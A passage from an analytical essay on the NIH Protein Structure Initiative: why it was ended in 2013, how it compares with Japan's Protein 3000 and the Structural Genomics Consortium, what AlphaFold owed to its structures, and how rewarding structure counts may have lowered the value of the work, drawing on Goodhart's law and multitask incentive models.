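| Chemical modifications | 1.34 | 1.78 | 1.32 |

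The paper's figure of about 30 percent more annotations comes from the average of the eight ratios, which is 1.34. This average gives a rare type of label, such as disease, as much weight as a common one. Adding up all the labels instead reduces the advantage to about 20 percent. The partnership proteins also had fewer labels for molecular function, which DePietro and colleagues attribute to the partnerships choosing fewer enzymes.

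The larger problem, as with Berg's figures for assigned functions, is that biologists may have known the information in the labels before anyone solved the structure. The measure is therefore good evidence that the centers had moved toward proteins biologists cared about, as the 2007 panel had asked, but it doesn't show that the partners learned anything from the structures.

Centers could also raise the score without doing more useful work. Another structure of a famous human protein would score very well, while the first structure of an unknown protein would score badly even if it revealed what the protein does. DePietro and colleagues recognized a version of this problem when they pointed out that newly designed proteins would have few labels however important they were. They suggested looking at publications and follow-up studies as well.

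The partnerships seem to have produced few structures by then. If the centers kept up their earlier average of about 550 a year, 117 structures would be roughly a tenth of the phase's output or less. Harder proteins explain part of this. Given the tenfold gap in success rates that Montelione reported in 2005, a center that devoted 70 percent of its attempts to eukaryotic proteins would get only 19 percent of its structures from them. Some of the collaborative effort also went to proteins that scientists outside the partnerships nominated. Some partnerships also started late, since NIH (2011) was still inviting applications for new ones the following spring.

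### The decision not to renew

By the time DePietro and colleagues published their results in October 2013, NIGMS had already announced that the program would end.

In March 2013, automatic federal spending cuts known as sequestration took 5 percent from NIH's budget. Ward Smith (2013), who headed the NIGMS branch responsible for structural genomics, told the program's investigators in May that center awards would shrink by 3.5 percent. Jon Lorsch became director of NIGMS in August, and in September the institute announced that it would wind down the program.

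NIGMS let the existing awards run until the middle of 2015. The council had approved the previous phase about 17 months before it began, so on a similar schedule NIGMS would have had to decide on a fourth phase by early 2014, close to when it decided to end the program.

*Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax*, a news report that Scientific American reprinted from Nature, gives the main reasons for ending the PSI. Lorsch said that the tight budget had influenced him and that NIGMS should put research proposed by investigators ahead of programs designed by NIH. An advisory council had also concluded that the PSI was successful but had run its course. The article paraphrases that conclusion without giving the council's reasoning, so it is unclear what the council meant by success. NIGMS lists a report by a PSI:Biology evaluation team dated September 24, 2013, so it did have a recent assessment.

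Lorsch explained his policy more fully on NIGMS's blog in January 2014. In the early 1990s, 99 percent of the institute's grant budget had gone to research that investigators proposed. That share had since fallen to 80 percent, mainly because NIGMS had started many programs of its own while Congress was doubling NIH's budget between 1998 and 2003. Lorsch thought there had been good reasons to experiment with new fields such as structural genomics. But the budget had stopped growing, and the programs competed with ordinary grants. The share of applications that NIGMS funded had fallen to just below 20 percent.

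He also argued that nobody knows where the next major advance will come from, so the best strategy is to fund many scientists who follow their own curiosity. In a post a year later, Lorsch cited studies that found that, on average, large budgets did not give the best return in basic science. These are reasons to be wary of concentrating money, but the PSI was designed to produce a shared resource, and comparing ordinary laboratories can't show whether such a program is worthwhile.

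### Whether low biological value ended the program

Petsko was delighted, and said of the program, "Put a stake through its heart". He told Nature that a few hundred individual investigators would probably have found more relevant proteins with the same money.

The order of events doesn't fit that explanation well. NIGMS renewed the program just over a year after the panel's critical report and was prepared to spend as much as $69.9 million a year, the same as before. It decided to close the program three years after the centers began working under the new policy.

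NIGMS was also closing or reviewing programs that had not faced the same criticism. In November 2013 it announced that its network for pharmacogenomics, the study of how genes affect people's responses to drugs, would lose its protected budget. The network had received $404 million over 13 years. Lorsch said the field had matured enough for its scientists to compete with other applicants. NIH's institute for neurological disorders had already ended about 15 programs, most dating from around 2000.

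NIGMS evaluated its systems biology centers in the same examination of large programs, according to its *Update on the National Centers for Systems Biology Program* (2014). The outside reviewers told NIGMS that ending the whole program would be premature because the field was still developing. Whether a field still needed protection seems to have mattered, and structural genomics had a weaker claim to protection because its methods worked and had already spread.

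The shortage of money cannot be the whole explanation either. In January 2014 Congress gave NIGMS about $66 million more than in the previous year, almost as much as the PSI cost, but the institute still went ahead with the closure.

Ending the PSI also would not have done much for ordinary applicants. NIGMS grants averaged $343,000 a year in 2004, so $70 million a year would support about 200 of them. Since grants usually lasted four years, about 50 new ones could start each year. NIGMS expected 100 extra grants to raise its success rate by a little over two percentage points, so 50 would raise it by about one. The rate rose from 20 to 25 percent in 2014, but the PSI's centers were still receiving money then. Lorsch's general preference for investigators' own proposals explains the closure better than the savings do.

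Still, doubts about the program's value probably mattered. Lorsch was willing to keep targeted programs that were likely to have a major impact on a large part of biomedical research. If most biologists had relied on the PSI's structures, NIGMS would have had a strong reason to make an exception. Instead, Stefano Bertuzzi, the head of the American Society for Cell Biology, supported the decision. He argued that ending entire programs does less harm than trimming everything, not that the structures lacked value. But his members were among the biologists PSI:Biology was supposed to win over, and he did not ask NIGMS to spare it.

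Official explanations also tend to be polite. An institute that has spent nearly a billion dollars on a program has good reason to call it a success, and "run its course" could mean the institute believed that further structures were not worth the cost. Most likely, the criticism led directly to the redesign and later left the program with too few defenders when a new director wanted to move money elsewhere.

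Steven Almo, who led one of the four large centers, thought NIGMS was stopping too soon. His group at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine was studying immune system proteins that might become drugs or drug targets, and he told Nature that the program was "in the position to start applying this in a powerful way". Almo had an obvious interest in the program's survival, but he was right that three years was a short time to judge partnerships on difficult proteins. However, supporters had already asked for two or three more years in 2008, and by 2013 they still had little published evidence of how biologists had used the structures.

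### What NIGMS tried to keep

After announcing the closure, Lorsch appointed two committees to decide which of the program's resources were worth preserving. One consisted of structural biologists and scientists who used their data, and the other of NIH staff. In April 2014 NIGMS also asked the public which structural biology resources had a high impact, including those the PSI had not funded. The committees issued their report that December.

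Meanwhile the centers' budgets were shrinking. NIGMS's plan for 2014 cut most continuing awards of the type they held by 10 percent. The institute said it would keep supporting structural biology through ordinary grants, new technology and access to important equipment and data, so the centers' scientists would have to compete with other researchers for money. Lorsch wanted to move the PSI's funds into ordinary grants gradually, because spending them all in one year would make the success rate for grant applications jump briefly and then fall.

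The Knowledgebase needed a new host. Advisers to RCSB PDB (2013), the American organization that helps run the Protein Data Bank, suggested merging it into the Data Bank and asking NIH for money to maintain it. The structures were already there, and anyone could still use them.

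## What other structure programs and AlphaFold show about its value

While the PSI was running, two other large programs were also solving protein structures in bulk, one in Japan and one with laboratories in Toronto, Oxford and Stockholm. Like the PSI, both had numerical goals, but they chose their proteins differently, so they offer some evidence on whether the PSI's troubles came from counting structures or from its choice of proteins. In 2020, five years after the PSI closed, AlphaFold, a program trained on the Protein Data Bank, predicted many structures almost as accurately as experiments could determine them. Some structural genomics researchers took this as vindication.

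### Japan's 3,000 structures

The Protein 3000 project ran from April 2002 to March 2007. *A sociological inquiry into the construction of policy and scientific community* (Fukushima, 2014) traces its target to a budget negotiation. RIKEN, a large government research institute, had first proposed an international center with a large number of NMR spectrometers. The proposal met reluctance to concentrate so much money in one field and became a plan to solve a fixed number of structures. Researchers then put the number of basic protein structures at 10,000, of which Japan would solve about a third.

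It was unclear at first what would count toward the goal. KEK, an accelerator laboratory that took part, described it as "3000 structures or unique folds". Finding 3,000 unique folds was probably impossible, since the PSI's planners thought only about 1,000 existed, but the project could reach 3,000 structures without any of them being novel.

According to NPPSFA's *Project Overview*, RIKEN took on 2,500 of the proteins. University groups and other institutes took the remaining 500, which they chose to fit seven biological topics. The budget was 58 billion yen, or roughly $500 million at the time. The PSI had spent about the same by July 2007, including its beamlines.

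The project beat its target, though its supporters disagree about the margin. In *The evolution of structural genomics*, Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues (2022) report 3,199 entries in the Protein Data Bank. The official overview lists 4,517 solved structures, of which 3,923 were in the archive by the end of March 2007. Perhaps the lower figure excludes entries not yet released, or additional entries for the same protein.

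Standley and colleagues also write that the project covered 1,192 unique protein families, compared with 597 for the PSI by the same measure. The two-to-one ratio isn't a fair comparison because the figures cover different periods. Chandonia and Brenner had published the figure of 597 for the PSI's work up to January 2005, a little over four years into a fifteen-year program. The Japanese figure seems to cover the whole project.

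| | Protein 3000, whole project | PSI to January 2005 | PSI to July 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structures (distinct chains in the middle column) | 3,199 | 1,043 | 2,500 |
| Novel | 1,192 | 597 | about 1,400 |
| Share novel | 37% | 57% | 57% (assumed) |

The last column is based on a constant share of novel structures for the PSI, which is probably too low for its later years. On that basis, the PSI was slightly ahead on novelty at a similar cost by the time the Japanese project ended, while Japan was ahead on the total number of structures.

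Critics attacked Protein 3000 anyway. It was the most expensive life science project the Japanese government had ever funded, and the scientific press reported complaints about how it had distributed the money. The project had reported 4,195 research papers and 403 patent applications, so its problem was not a shortage of papers, as the PSI's arguably was.

Fukushima's account only partly supports reading this as a second, independent verdict against solving structures in bulk. Japanese structural biologists did doubt the scientific premise that experimenters could solve a set of basic structures and leave the rest to computers. Computational biologists, who had pushed for the idea in the United States, played only a limited part in Japan. But some of the anger had other causes. Supporters of the original NMR center resented its conversion into a production target. The 2001 merger of two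 government bodies with different ideas about research turned a RIKEN plan into a national one at short notice. The division of labor then left RIKEN to solve most of the structures, on a scale that most structural biologists found alien.

Fukushima concludes that the work went ahead before the participants had agreed on its scientific or social value. The Japanese case therefore shows that a program can exceed its target and still leave people disagreeing about its value. It is weaker evidence that the structures had little value, because people would have complained about the politics even if the structures had been very useful.

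Japan's next program, the Targeted Proteins Research Program, began in 2007 and had a much better reception. *「ターゲットタンパク研究プログラム」中間評価報告書（抄）* (2009), the interim evaluation by Japan's science ministry, MEXT, reports that the program chose proteins by considering whether a structure would help explain an important biological function and whether the list included proteins whose structures were hard to solve. A PSI-2 center that chose proteins for their difficulty would have lowered its own structure count.

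The evaluators also looked at what happened after a structure was solved. They praised one team for solving the structures of two proteins involved in moving material inside cells, but found the link to function still weak and noted that the team's structural and functional groups did not seem to have published together. According to the Council for Science and Technology's *事後評価票* (2011), the final evaluation, the program had appointed directors and officers to manage progress because of lessons from Protein 3000. Their most important job was to coordinate the work within each project.

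Protein 3000 deserves some credit for its successor, which used its beamlines and methods. It had made the ordinary parts of structure determination routine enough that the ministry could fund the difficult ones.

### A target list agreed with the funders

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), a not-for-profit partnership of public funders and companies, began in 2003. It emphasized structure counts at least as much as the PSI did. According to The Scientist's *Big numbers, new tools at Keystone*, the SGC's chief executive, Aled Edwards of the University of Toronto, said its goals were 50 structures in the year to June 2005, 112 the next year and 224 the year after. About 18 months into production, it had solved about 180, more than its combined goal for the first two years.

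The difference was in which structures counted. The SGC worked from a list, agreed with its funders beforehand, of proteins from humans and from parasites, including those that cause malaria and toxoplasmosis. Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues (2009) explain in *SGC* that the consortium chose its targets from particular families of human proteins that mattered to medicine. Working through a family let its scientists compare the members and reuse methods that had worked on one of them.

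A PSI center that could not crystallize a human protein could solve a bacterial relative instead and still get full credit. At the SGC, the relative would have counted only if it was also on its target list. If the list was longer than the goal, SGC staff could still start with the proteins that crystallized most readily, but a funder had agreed that those proteins were worth solving.

The SGC's costs also bear on the trade-off the PSI's centers faced. Its structures cost an average of about $125,000 each, according to The Scientist, while the 14 PSI-2 centers together spent about $104,000 per structure, mostly on bacterial proteins. The comparison suggests that a center could solve many human proteins for far less than ten times the cost of a bacterial one each, which was Lance Stewart's upper limit for eukaryotes.

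The comparison is rough, since Edwards had a program to promote and the SGC may have accounted for its equipment differently. The SGC also chose families in which success with one member helped with the next, so its average is a poor guide to human proteins in general. Still, if those figures are even nearly right, NIGMS could have asked its large centers for many more human proteins in 2005 without a collapse in output.

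By 2009 the SGC had released more than 800 structures. Lee and colleagues call more than 700 of them "novel and unique", but they almost certainly don't mean novel in NIGMS's sense. Members of one protein family are often more than 30 percent identical, so if a group solved a family protein by protein, most structures after the first few would not count as novel under the PSI's definition, even though drug designers need them.

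Another advantage of the SGC was that scientists already knew the biochemical function of its targets, and often their biological role, so a new structure could answer questions people were already asking. Lee and colleagues describe the intended "customers" as medicinal chemists, clinicians and other people with little training in structural biology. The consortium could not write a paper on every structure either, so from 2005 it published interactive files in which an expert on the protein family explained the structure and readers could click on a phrase to see the feature it described. By 2009 there were more than 500 of these files, covering over 600 structures. The PSI's closest equivalent, TOPSAN, started a year after the SGC's files and covered a single center at first.

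Users had downloaded the files more than 25,000 times, or about 50 times each. This is better evidence than a count of structures because it records what people outside the SGC did. However, a download does not show that anyone learned something, and the four people who wrote the account all had ties to the consortium or its software supplier. The SGC also supplied 61 percent of the public structures from the group of parasites that includes the malaria parasite, but that figure does not show whether malaria researchers used them.

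The SGC outlived the PSI, more plausibly because its users were among its funders than because of its target list. A drug company that helps fund a program and choose its proteins has a reason to defend it, whereas few cell biologists had any stake in whether NIGMS renewed the PSI. The list alone may not explain the SGC's survival, because from 2010 the PSI:Biology centers also solved proteins that biologists had requested, and NIGMS still decided in 2013 not to renew the program.

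The mix of funders could have mattered just as much. The PSI depended on one institute, so a new director with different priorities could end it. The tuberculosis consortium also outlasted its PSI funding by drawing on several sources. But it too had chosen proteins with drug researchers in mind, so its survival fits either explanation.

By 2009 the SGC was also developing chemical probes, small molecules that scientists can use to test what a protein does, and making them freely available. A program that had promised only structures would have been harder to justify once structures became easier to get. The list probably made the SGC's structures more useful, but the program's history doesn't show that the list was the reason it lasted.

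### What AlphaFold learned from the archive

AlphaFold is a program from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that predicts a protein's structure from its amino-acid sequence. Its second version far outperformed the other entrants in the 2020 round of CASP, the blind prediction contest that Moult had helped to run since 1994. Standley and colleagues note that by late 2022, a public database held AlphaFold models for nearly every known protein without an experimental structure.

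AlphaFold can predict a protein's structure even when no related protein's structure has been solved. It starts from an alignment of the protein's sequence with those of related proteins from many organisms. If two positions tend to change together over evolution, the amino acids there may touch in the folded protein. A neural network uses such patterns to predict where each atom sits. DeepMind trained the network on sequences whose structures were in the archive, repeatedly comparing its predictions with the experimental structures and adjusting it to reduce the errors.

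Novel structures are likely to be more useful than near repeats for this kind of training, because a protein from an unfamiliar family can expose errors that earlier training did not correct. If a network already predicts an enzyme's shape correctly, training it on the same enzyme with a drug attached would improve its predictions little.

Novel structures also mattered to the CASP contest, whose hardest test requires proteins without a solved relative, since modelers could otherwise copy most of the answer. The PSI's centers were a reliable source of these proteins. Without a steady supply, modelers would have found it harder to tell real progress from methods that worked only on proteins they had already seen.

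Standley and colleagues conclude that the revolution in prediction "depended directly on the existence of the structural coverage of the PDB". Because coverage was the goal of structural genomics, they think the critics of Protein 3000 judged it too quickly. Michalska and Joachimiak similarly say that the unique folds from structural genomics provided training data that enormously improved the models in the 2020 contest. Both articles come from people who worked in or alongside these programs. That is no reason to dismiss them, but neither article measures how much the structures contributed.

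A crude estimate of how much structural genomics contributed to AlphaFold depends heavily on what one counts. By Michalska and Joachimiak's count, structural genomics programs worldwide had solved more than 14,000 structures, about 7 percent of the nearly 200,000 entries in the archive in 2022. The PSI solved nearly 7,000 of the 14,000, or about half. But in the early 2000s, structural genomics supplied around half of the first structures from new protein families. If AlphaFold learned mainly from the variety of structures, these programs contributed much more than 7 percent.

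Even the larger share would show only that AlphaFold used the structures, not that it needed them, as the claim of vindication requires. Researchers could test this by training the same network twice, once without any structural genomics entries and once without an equal number of other entries chosen at random. If the first network did clearly worse on unfamiliar proteins, the novelty of those structures mattered.

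That test would still be too generous to the PSI. Ordinary laboratories would probably have solved structures from some of the PSI's families anyway, perhaps a few years later, so a fair test would put those structures back.

Either result is plausible. Proteins from unrelated families are built from the same helices and strands, packed according to the same physics, so a network could learn most of the rules from a fraction of the archive. But errors are most likely on rare shapes, which structural genomics was unusually good at finding.

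Structures were also only one of the things AlphaFold needed. Standley and colleagues ran an older prediction method on 517 proteins, changing only the alignments. When they used an alignment program that is better at reconstructing evolutionary history, the models got significantly worse. Model quality recovered after they adjusted the program to focus on the target protein. AlphaFold is a different method, but it also depends on alignments, and the sequences in them came from genome projects. It also needed better network designs and faster computers, which the PSI did not fund.

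The PSI helped supply CASP with proteins while prediction was still poor, but it is hard to say that the contest would have failed without it. CASP held three more rounds after the PSI closed, including the one AlphaFold won decisively, and the organizers found enough proteins elsewhere.

The evidence so far suggests that the PSI made the archive more varied, which probably helped AlphaFold somewhat. Without a result from something like the training test, we don't know whether the PSI brought accurate prediction forward by a month or several years.

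### Whether a later benefit justifies the spending

The PSI's value depends heavily on the length of that delay. Suppose, for illustration, that accurate predictions are worth $2 billion a year to biology and that the PSI cost $1 billion. The program would then have paid for itself by bringing those predictions forward six months. But the money was spent around 2008 on average, and the benefit arrived around 2020, so with a discount rate of 5 percent a year, the break-even point is nearly 11 months. An advance of a few weeks would have covered only a small part of the cost, while an advance of three years would have made the PSI one of NIH's better investments, whatever biologists thought of the individual structures.

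Supporters can fairly say that this benefit was closer to the original plan than it looks. NIGMS's long-range goal had been to make the structures of most proteins easy to obtain from their DNA sequences, and AlphaFold came close. The planners had expected modelers to work from the solved structures of related proteins, and did not foresee a neural network that would learn general rules from the whole archive. But Chandonia and Brenner had expected the full collection to be worth more than the sum of its structures, and a panel that asked biologists for their opinions in 2007 could not have measured that added value.

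A serious weakness of this argument is that it could be used to justify collecting almost any data. People remember the archive that AlphaFold was trained on and forget the many collections that nobody found a use for. A funder in 2007 could not tell whether its own collection would prove useful. The 100 to 200 research grants that Petsko wanted instead might also have led to something unexpected, but nobody can know what, because that research never happened. If supporters count the PSI's lucky consequences, they also have to allow for some from those grants.

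A good outcome also does not show that the original decision was sound. A funder has to decide based on what it can know at the time. By 2007, the expected way to get useful models was to base them on known structures of related proteins, and the panel had examined this approach and found it disappointing. The panel could reasonably conclude that the large centers were not cost-effective. It had less reason to conclude that varied structures had no long-term value, because it had no way to measure that value, and its own recommendation to spend more on computation would have made the collection more useful.

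Some delayed benefits came fairly soon. Standley and colleagues describe a human protein called Zc3h12a, whose function nobody knew in 2008. Mice without the gene developed severe immune disease. Standley tried to model part of the protein and got only weak matches, but in one of them the shared amino acids formed a tight cluster. The matching structure, which the article describes as a Protein 3000 target, also had no known function. Its shape resembled that of a family of enzymes that cut RNA, in which a similar cluster holds the magnesium needed for the reaction. Experiments then confirmed that the human protein cuts RNA too. Scientists renamed it Regnase-1 and later found that suppressing it in immune cells makes them better at attacking tumors.

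Standley and colleagues argue that biologists who studied only interesting proteins would have skipped the one that provided the clue. That seems right, and the best evidence for novelty is a specific discovery like this one, made with a structure nobody had asked for. Their further claim, that the human protein would still have its old name, is too strong. The sick mice had already made the protein interesting, so other scientists would have kept studying it. The discovery also relied on ordinary laboratories that had worked out how the related enzymes function.

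The prediction was made within about two years of the Japanese project's end. A funder could therefore have learned something about the value of novel structures before AlphaFold by looking for such cases. It would have had to count how often they occurred, because one success among thousands of structures does not establish a rate.

AlphaFold has also made part of the PSI's output obsolete. The program's structures were mainly meant to help biologists model related proteins, but biologists no longer need a solved relative to get a good model of most single proteins. A structure from 2005 could serve as a template for about 15 years before AlphaFold replaced it, but one from 2014 had only about six. If NIGMS had known in 2000 that AlphaFold was coming, it would have wanted enough varied structures to train a network, as early as possible, and would have had little reason to pay for complete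 coverage.

NIGMS could not have known from the number of models when that point had arrived. Protein 3000 had already released a database of about 6 million predicted structures by 2006, according to RIKEN's *3-D protein models make grand debut* (2006). AlphaFold's great advance was in accuracy, which a count of models does not measure.

Prediction was also much less successful at first with some of the questions that the 2007 panel cared about most. Standley and colleagues tested the version of AlphaFold for protein complexes on 25 antibodies bound to their targets. It got three right, and in 20 of the other 22 it put the antibody in the wrong place. Later programs have improved, but in 2022 scientists usually still needed an experiment to learn how an antibody binds a virus. Many such experiments produce new complexes of proteins already in the archive, and these would have scored at or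 near zero on the PSI's measure of novelty.

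## Why rewarding a count can lower the value of the work

A count that leaves out something important may do little harm if nobody acts on it, but NIGMS considered a center's structure count when deciding whether to give it an award and whether to let it keep one. By then, social scientists had been warning for decades about tying rewards to counts, and economists had worked out when doing so lowers the overall value of the work.

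### Two laws from the 1970s

The Reserve Bank of Australia identifies the first reference to Goodhart's law as a paper that Charles Goodhart, an adviser to the Bank of England, wrote for a July 1975 conference in Sydney. In the early 1970s, central banks began to set targets for the amount of money in the economy in order to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the measure of money that had tracked incomes, and hence inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In Goodhart's own account, which a central banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. He concluded that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...".

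Goodhart meant his law as a throwaway joke, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the best-known version in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social programs. He wrote that the more a quantitative indicator is used for social decisions, the "more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*).

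Campbell's law says that using a measure to make decisions tends to corrupt both the measure and the work it is meant to track. The work can suffer even if the measure stays accurate. For example, an employment office that rates its staff by how many people they place in jobs gives them a reason to concentrate on the applicants who are easiest to place. The number of placements can be accurate while the people who most need help get less of it. Similarly, the PSI's structures were real and anyone could count them, but the centers had good reason to work on proteins that were easy to solve.

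Goodhart's law applies more loosely to the PSI. In ordinary laboratories, a new structure usually meant that a biologist had a reason to study that protein. Once NIGMS began paying for structures in bulk, a new structure was a much weaker sign that anyone wanted it.

### A team with two jobs

Neither law predicts whether a target will do damage, or how much. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, give a more exact account. Economists had mostly modeled a job as a single task. In those models, a stronger reward led to more work, and its main drawback was that it made the worker's pay riskier. Holmstrom and Milgrom considered jobs with several tasks, some of which the employer cannot measure.

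One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Both effects can happen at once. In the model, a worker puts effort into each task until the burden of doing a little more equals the reward for it. If work on one task leaves less time or energy for another, raising the reward for the first reduces effort on the second.

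A small version shows how this could happen at a research center. All the numbers are invented. The team divides its effort between production, *p*, which the funder counts, and follow-up, *f*, which the funder doesn't count. Follow-up might include writing papers and helping biologists use the results. The cost of this effort to the team is

C = (p² + f² + 2gpf) / 2

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before. The number *g* measures how much the two tasks interfere with each other. It is zero when they don't interfere at all and near one when they draw on almost all the same time. The funder pays *b* for each unit of production and nothing for follow-up, but the scientists still value each unit of follow-up at *s*.

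A little more production raises the team's cost at the rate p + gf, and a little more follow-up raises it at the rate f + gp. The team stops where each rate equals the matching reward:

b = p + gf

s = f + gp

Solving the two equations together gives

p = (b − gs) / (1 − g²)

f = (s − gb) / (1 − g²)

Because *b* has a minus sign in the last line, follow-up falls when the funder raises the reward for production, even though the scientists care about follow-up as much as before.

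Suppose *g* is 0.5, *s* is 1, and a unit of follow-up is worth three times as much to the outside world as a unit of production.

| Reward for the count (b) | Production (p) | Follow-up (f) | Value (p + 3f) | Cost to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Doubling the reward triples the count, but the value of the work falls by a quarter. The cost of the team's effort also triples, so value minus cost falls from 2 to 0. A funder who looked only at the count would think the program was doing well.

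The larger reward does harm only if follow-up is worth more than twice as much as production, because with *g* at 0.5 every extra unit of production displaces half a unit of follow-up. If the two were worth the same, value would rise from 1.33 to 2. In general, the break-even ratio of follow-up's value to production's is 1/*g*. A funder therefore needs rough estimates of how much the two tasks compete and how much the uncounted one matters, and it usually has neither.

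The danger also depends on the scientists' own motivation. It is greatest with people who would have done the uncounted follow-up work without being asked. If scientists had no interest in follow-up, rewarding production would displace nothing.

The tasks can also help each other, which would make *g* negative. For example, a robot that purifies proteins for crystallization also supplies samples for testing the proteins' function, so rewarding production increases testing as well. Some of the PSI's equipment probably worked this way, but scientists at one large center reported that production schedules competed with writing papers and follow-up studies.

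The formulas hold only for rewards between 0.5 and 2. Above 2, the team has already stopped all follow-up, so value rises again with the reward, but the team's cost rises faster. Below 0.5, the team does only follow-up and value is 3, more than at any reward in the table. That result makes no sense for a structure center, which would have no structures to follow up on. The example is an argument against rewarding production very strongly, not against rewarding it at all.

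### Fixed pay and separate jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract is sometimes a fixed payment that ignores measured performance. They use the example of home remodeling, where contracts seldom reward a builder for finishing on time, though delays are common and can be very disruptive. The homeowner also wants care and helpful advice, which are hard to measure. If the job is worthless without these, and the builder can shift effort freely between care and speed, any bonus for speed makes the homeowner worse off.

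This result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems a reasonable assumption for many scientists. An ordinary research grant is already close to a fixed payment, since the money doesn't depend on the number of results, although the scientist's next grant may depend on it.

The employer can also split the job between two workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that it should give the tasks that are easiest to measure to one worker, with strong rewards, and the remaining tasks to the other. NIGMS did something similar when it paid the centers to solve structures and left studies of function to other scientists. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory supports this arrangement more than the program's critics did.

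But splitting a job works only if somebody does the second half, and NIGMS offered other scientists only grant supplements for doing it. Some of the uncounted work was also hard to hand to anyone else. The centers' own staff were best placed to write up the proteins they had just solved, because they knew the most about them. They also made many of the decisions about which proteins to attempt.

Unlike the model, the PSI rewarded centers with the prospect of keeping their funding rather than a fixed sum per structure. That prospect is harder to put a number on. The model explains the direction of the PSI's problem, but no one has the data to estimate its size.

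### Chance, extremes and gaming

Holmstrom and Milgrom explain how people allocate their effort. A measure can also mislead a funder that is only choosing among proteins, projects or teams. Manheim and Garrabrant define several ways this happens, which have different remedies.

A measure can favor items that score well by chance. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect *regressional*. They treat a score as the item's true value plus random error, so the top scorers tend to have both high value and errors in their favor. If value and error vary equally and independently, an item that scores 10 points above average will typically be only 5 points better than average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players by height alone.

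In that simple case, choosing by the score still helps, but less than the funder hopes. Other cases can be worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on how common very large errors are. When they are common enough, the highest scores come mostly from error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law *weak* when optimizing the measure further is useless and *strong* when it does harm.

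The PSI probably had some of this problem, since novelty seemed to make no difference to how often scientists cited the centers' structures.

A measure can also work within a familiar range and fail outside it, a failure Manheim and Garrabrant call *extremal*. In one of their examples, an instrument for measuring wind speed may be accurate in ordinary weather but read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer predict wind damage.

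This variant fits the PSI best. When laboratories solved structures one at a time, each for a reason, the number of new structures was a fair guide to progress in structural biology. The centers solved hundreds a year, many of proteins no biologist had asked about. Nobody measured the value of the structures year by year, so it is impossible to say when the link between the count and progress weakened or by how much. NIGMS's decisions also helped weaken it by separating the choice of proteins from biological questions. Manheim and Garrabrant would call that part *causal*, and they note that the variants often occur together.

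People can also manipulate a measure deliberately. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the supposed case of colonial India, where the British offered a reward for dead cobras and some people bred cobras to collect it. No one seems to have accused a PSI center of anything comparable in a published review. Such manipulation would have been hard to hide, because the structures were in a public archive and anyone could check how many were novel, as Chandonia and Brenner did.

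NIGMS allowed centers to choose the easiest member of a protein family, so doing so was not cheating. Manheim and Garrabrant classify both honest responses to an incentive and deliberate manipulation as *adversarial*, which makes the two easy to confuse. A funder can deter manipulation with audits, but audits would not have helped the PSI, because its centers were openly doing what NIGMS paid them to do.

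### When a count is a good target

The Human Genome Project's centers also sequenced DNA in bulk and reported their progress as a count of bases, yet few biologists think this made the result less useful. A count is a reasonable target when the items have similar value, the list is finite, there is a quality standard, and users want every item.

| Condition | Human Genome Project | PSI |
|---|---|---|
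| Items of similar value | No | No |
| Finite list | Yes, about 3 billion bases | No, new families kept appearing |
| Quality standard | Yes, at most one error in 10,000 bases | For structures, but not for the models based on them |
| Users who want every item | Largely | No |

The genome project did not meet all four conditions. Only 1 or 2 percent of the human genome codes for proteins, so some bases matter far more than others. This unevenness did little harm because the project meant to read nearly all of them, and the order of the work affected only when biologists got a particular stretch. The PSI, however, could solve only a small fraction of its possible targets, so its value depended heavily on which ones it chose.

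The genome project also left out hard cases. About 8 percent of the genome, much of it highly repetitive, remained unfinished until a consortium published the complete sequence in 2022. But biologists knew roughly how long the genome was, so they could estimate how much was missing. The PSI's count of structures, by contrast, did not show that few of them were membrane proteins.

A single reading of a stretch of DNA contains errors, so sequencers read each stretch several times and compare the results. The quality standard kept centers from finishing more bases by reading each one fewer times. Similarly, Holmstrom and Milgrom note that factories that pay workers by the piece often monitor quality carefully too.

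Users wanted the whole genome because they didn't know in advance where to look. The gene behind a disease, for example, could be anywhere in it. But a biologist who studied one protein generally wanted that protein's structure, and the structure of a distantly related protein was a poor substitute.

A program can sometimes create these conditions, as the Structural Genomics Consortium did by agreeing on its target list with its funders. NIGMS could have asked biologists to draw up a similar list, but it would have had to accept a smaller total.

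### Paying Australian universities for publications

The PSI is one program, and its critics and defenders never agreed on how to measure its value. Research papers offer a larger test, because governments have tied university funding to the number published. In the best-known case, Australia based part of its university funding on a raw count of publications.

*Modifying publication practices in response to funding formulas* (Butler, 2003) dates the first payments under the formula to the mid-1990s. The formula combined publications with research income and measures of graduate training. Many universities passed the money on to the departments or even the individuals who had earned it, so a researcher could benefit directly from publishing one more paper.

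In another paper, *Explaining Australia's increased share of ISI publications*, Butler reported that Australia's share of the papers in a major international index had risen by 25 percent in a decade, while its rank in citation impact among 11 developed countries had fallen from sixth in 1988 to tenth by 1993. She considered several explanations and compared two universities that had adopted different research strategies in the late 1980s. She concluded that the main cause was a growing culture of evaluation, in which funding depended on publication counts and hardly anyone looked at quality.

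The timing makes it hard to blame the formula itself for the fall in Australia's ranking. The ranking fell between 1988 and 1993, before the first payments as Butler dates them. Schneider, Aagaard and Bloch (2016), in *What happens when national research funding is linked to differentiated publication counts?*, date the link between funding and publication counts from 1993, which is still too late to explain the fall. Universities may already have been responding to broader pressure to publish, which would fit Butler's wording, but then the fall gives little evidence of the formula's effect.

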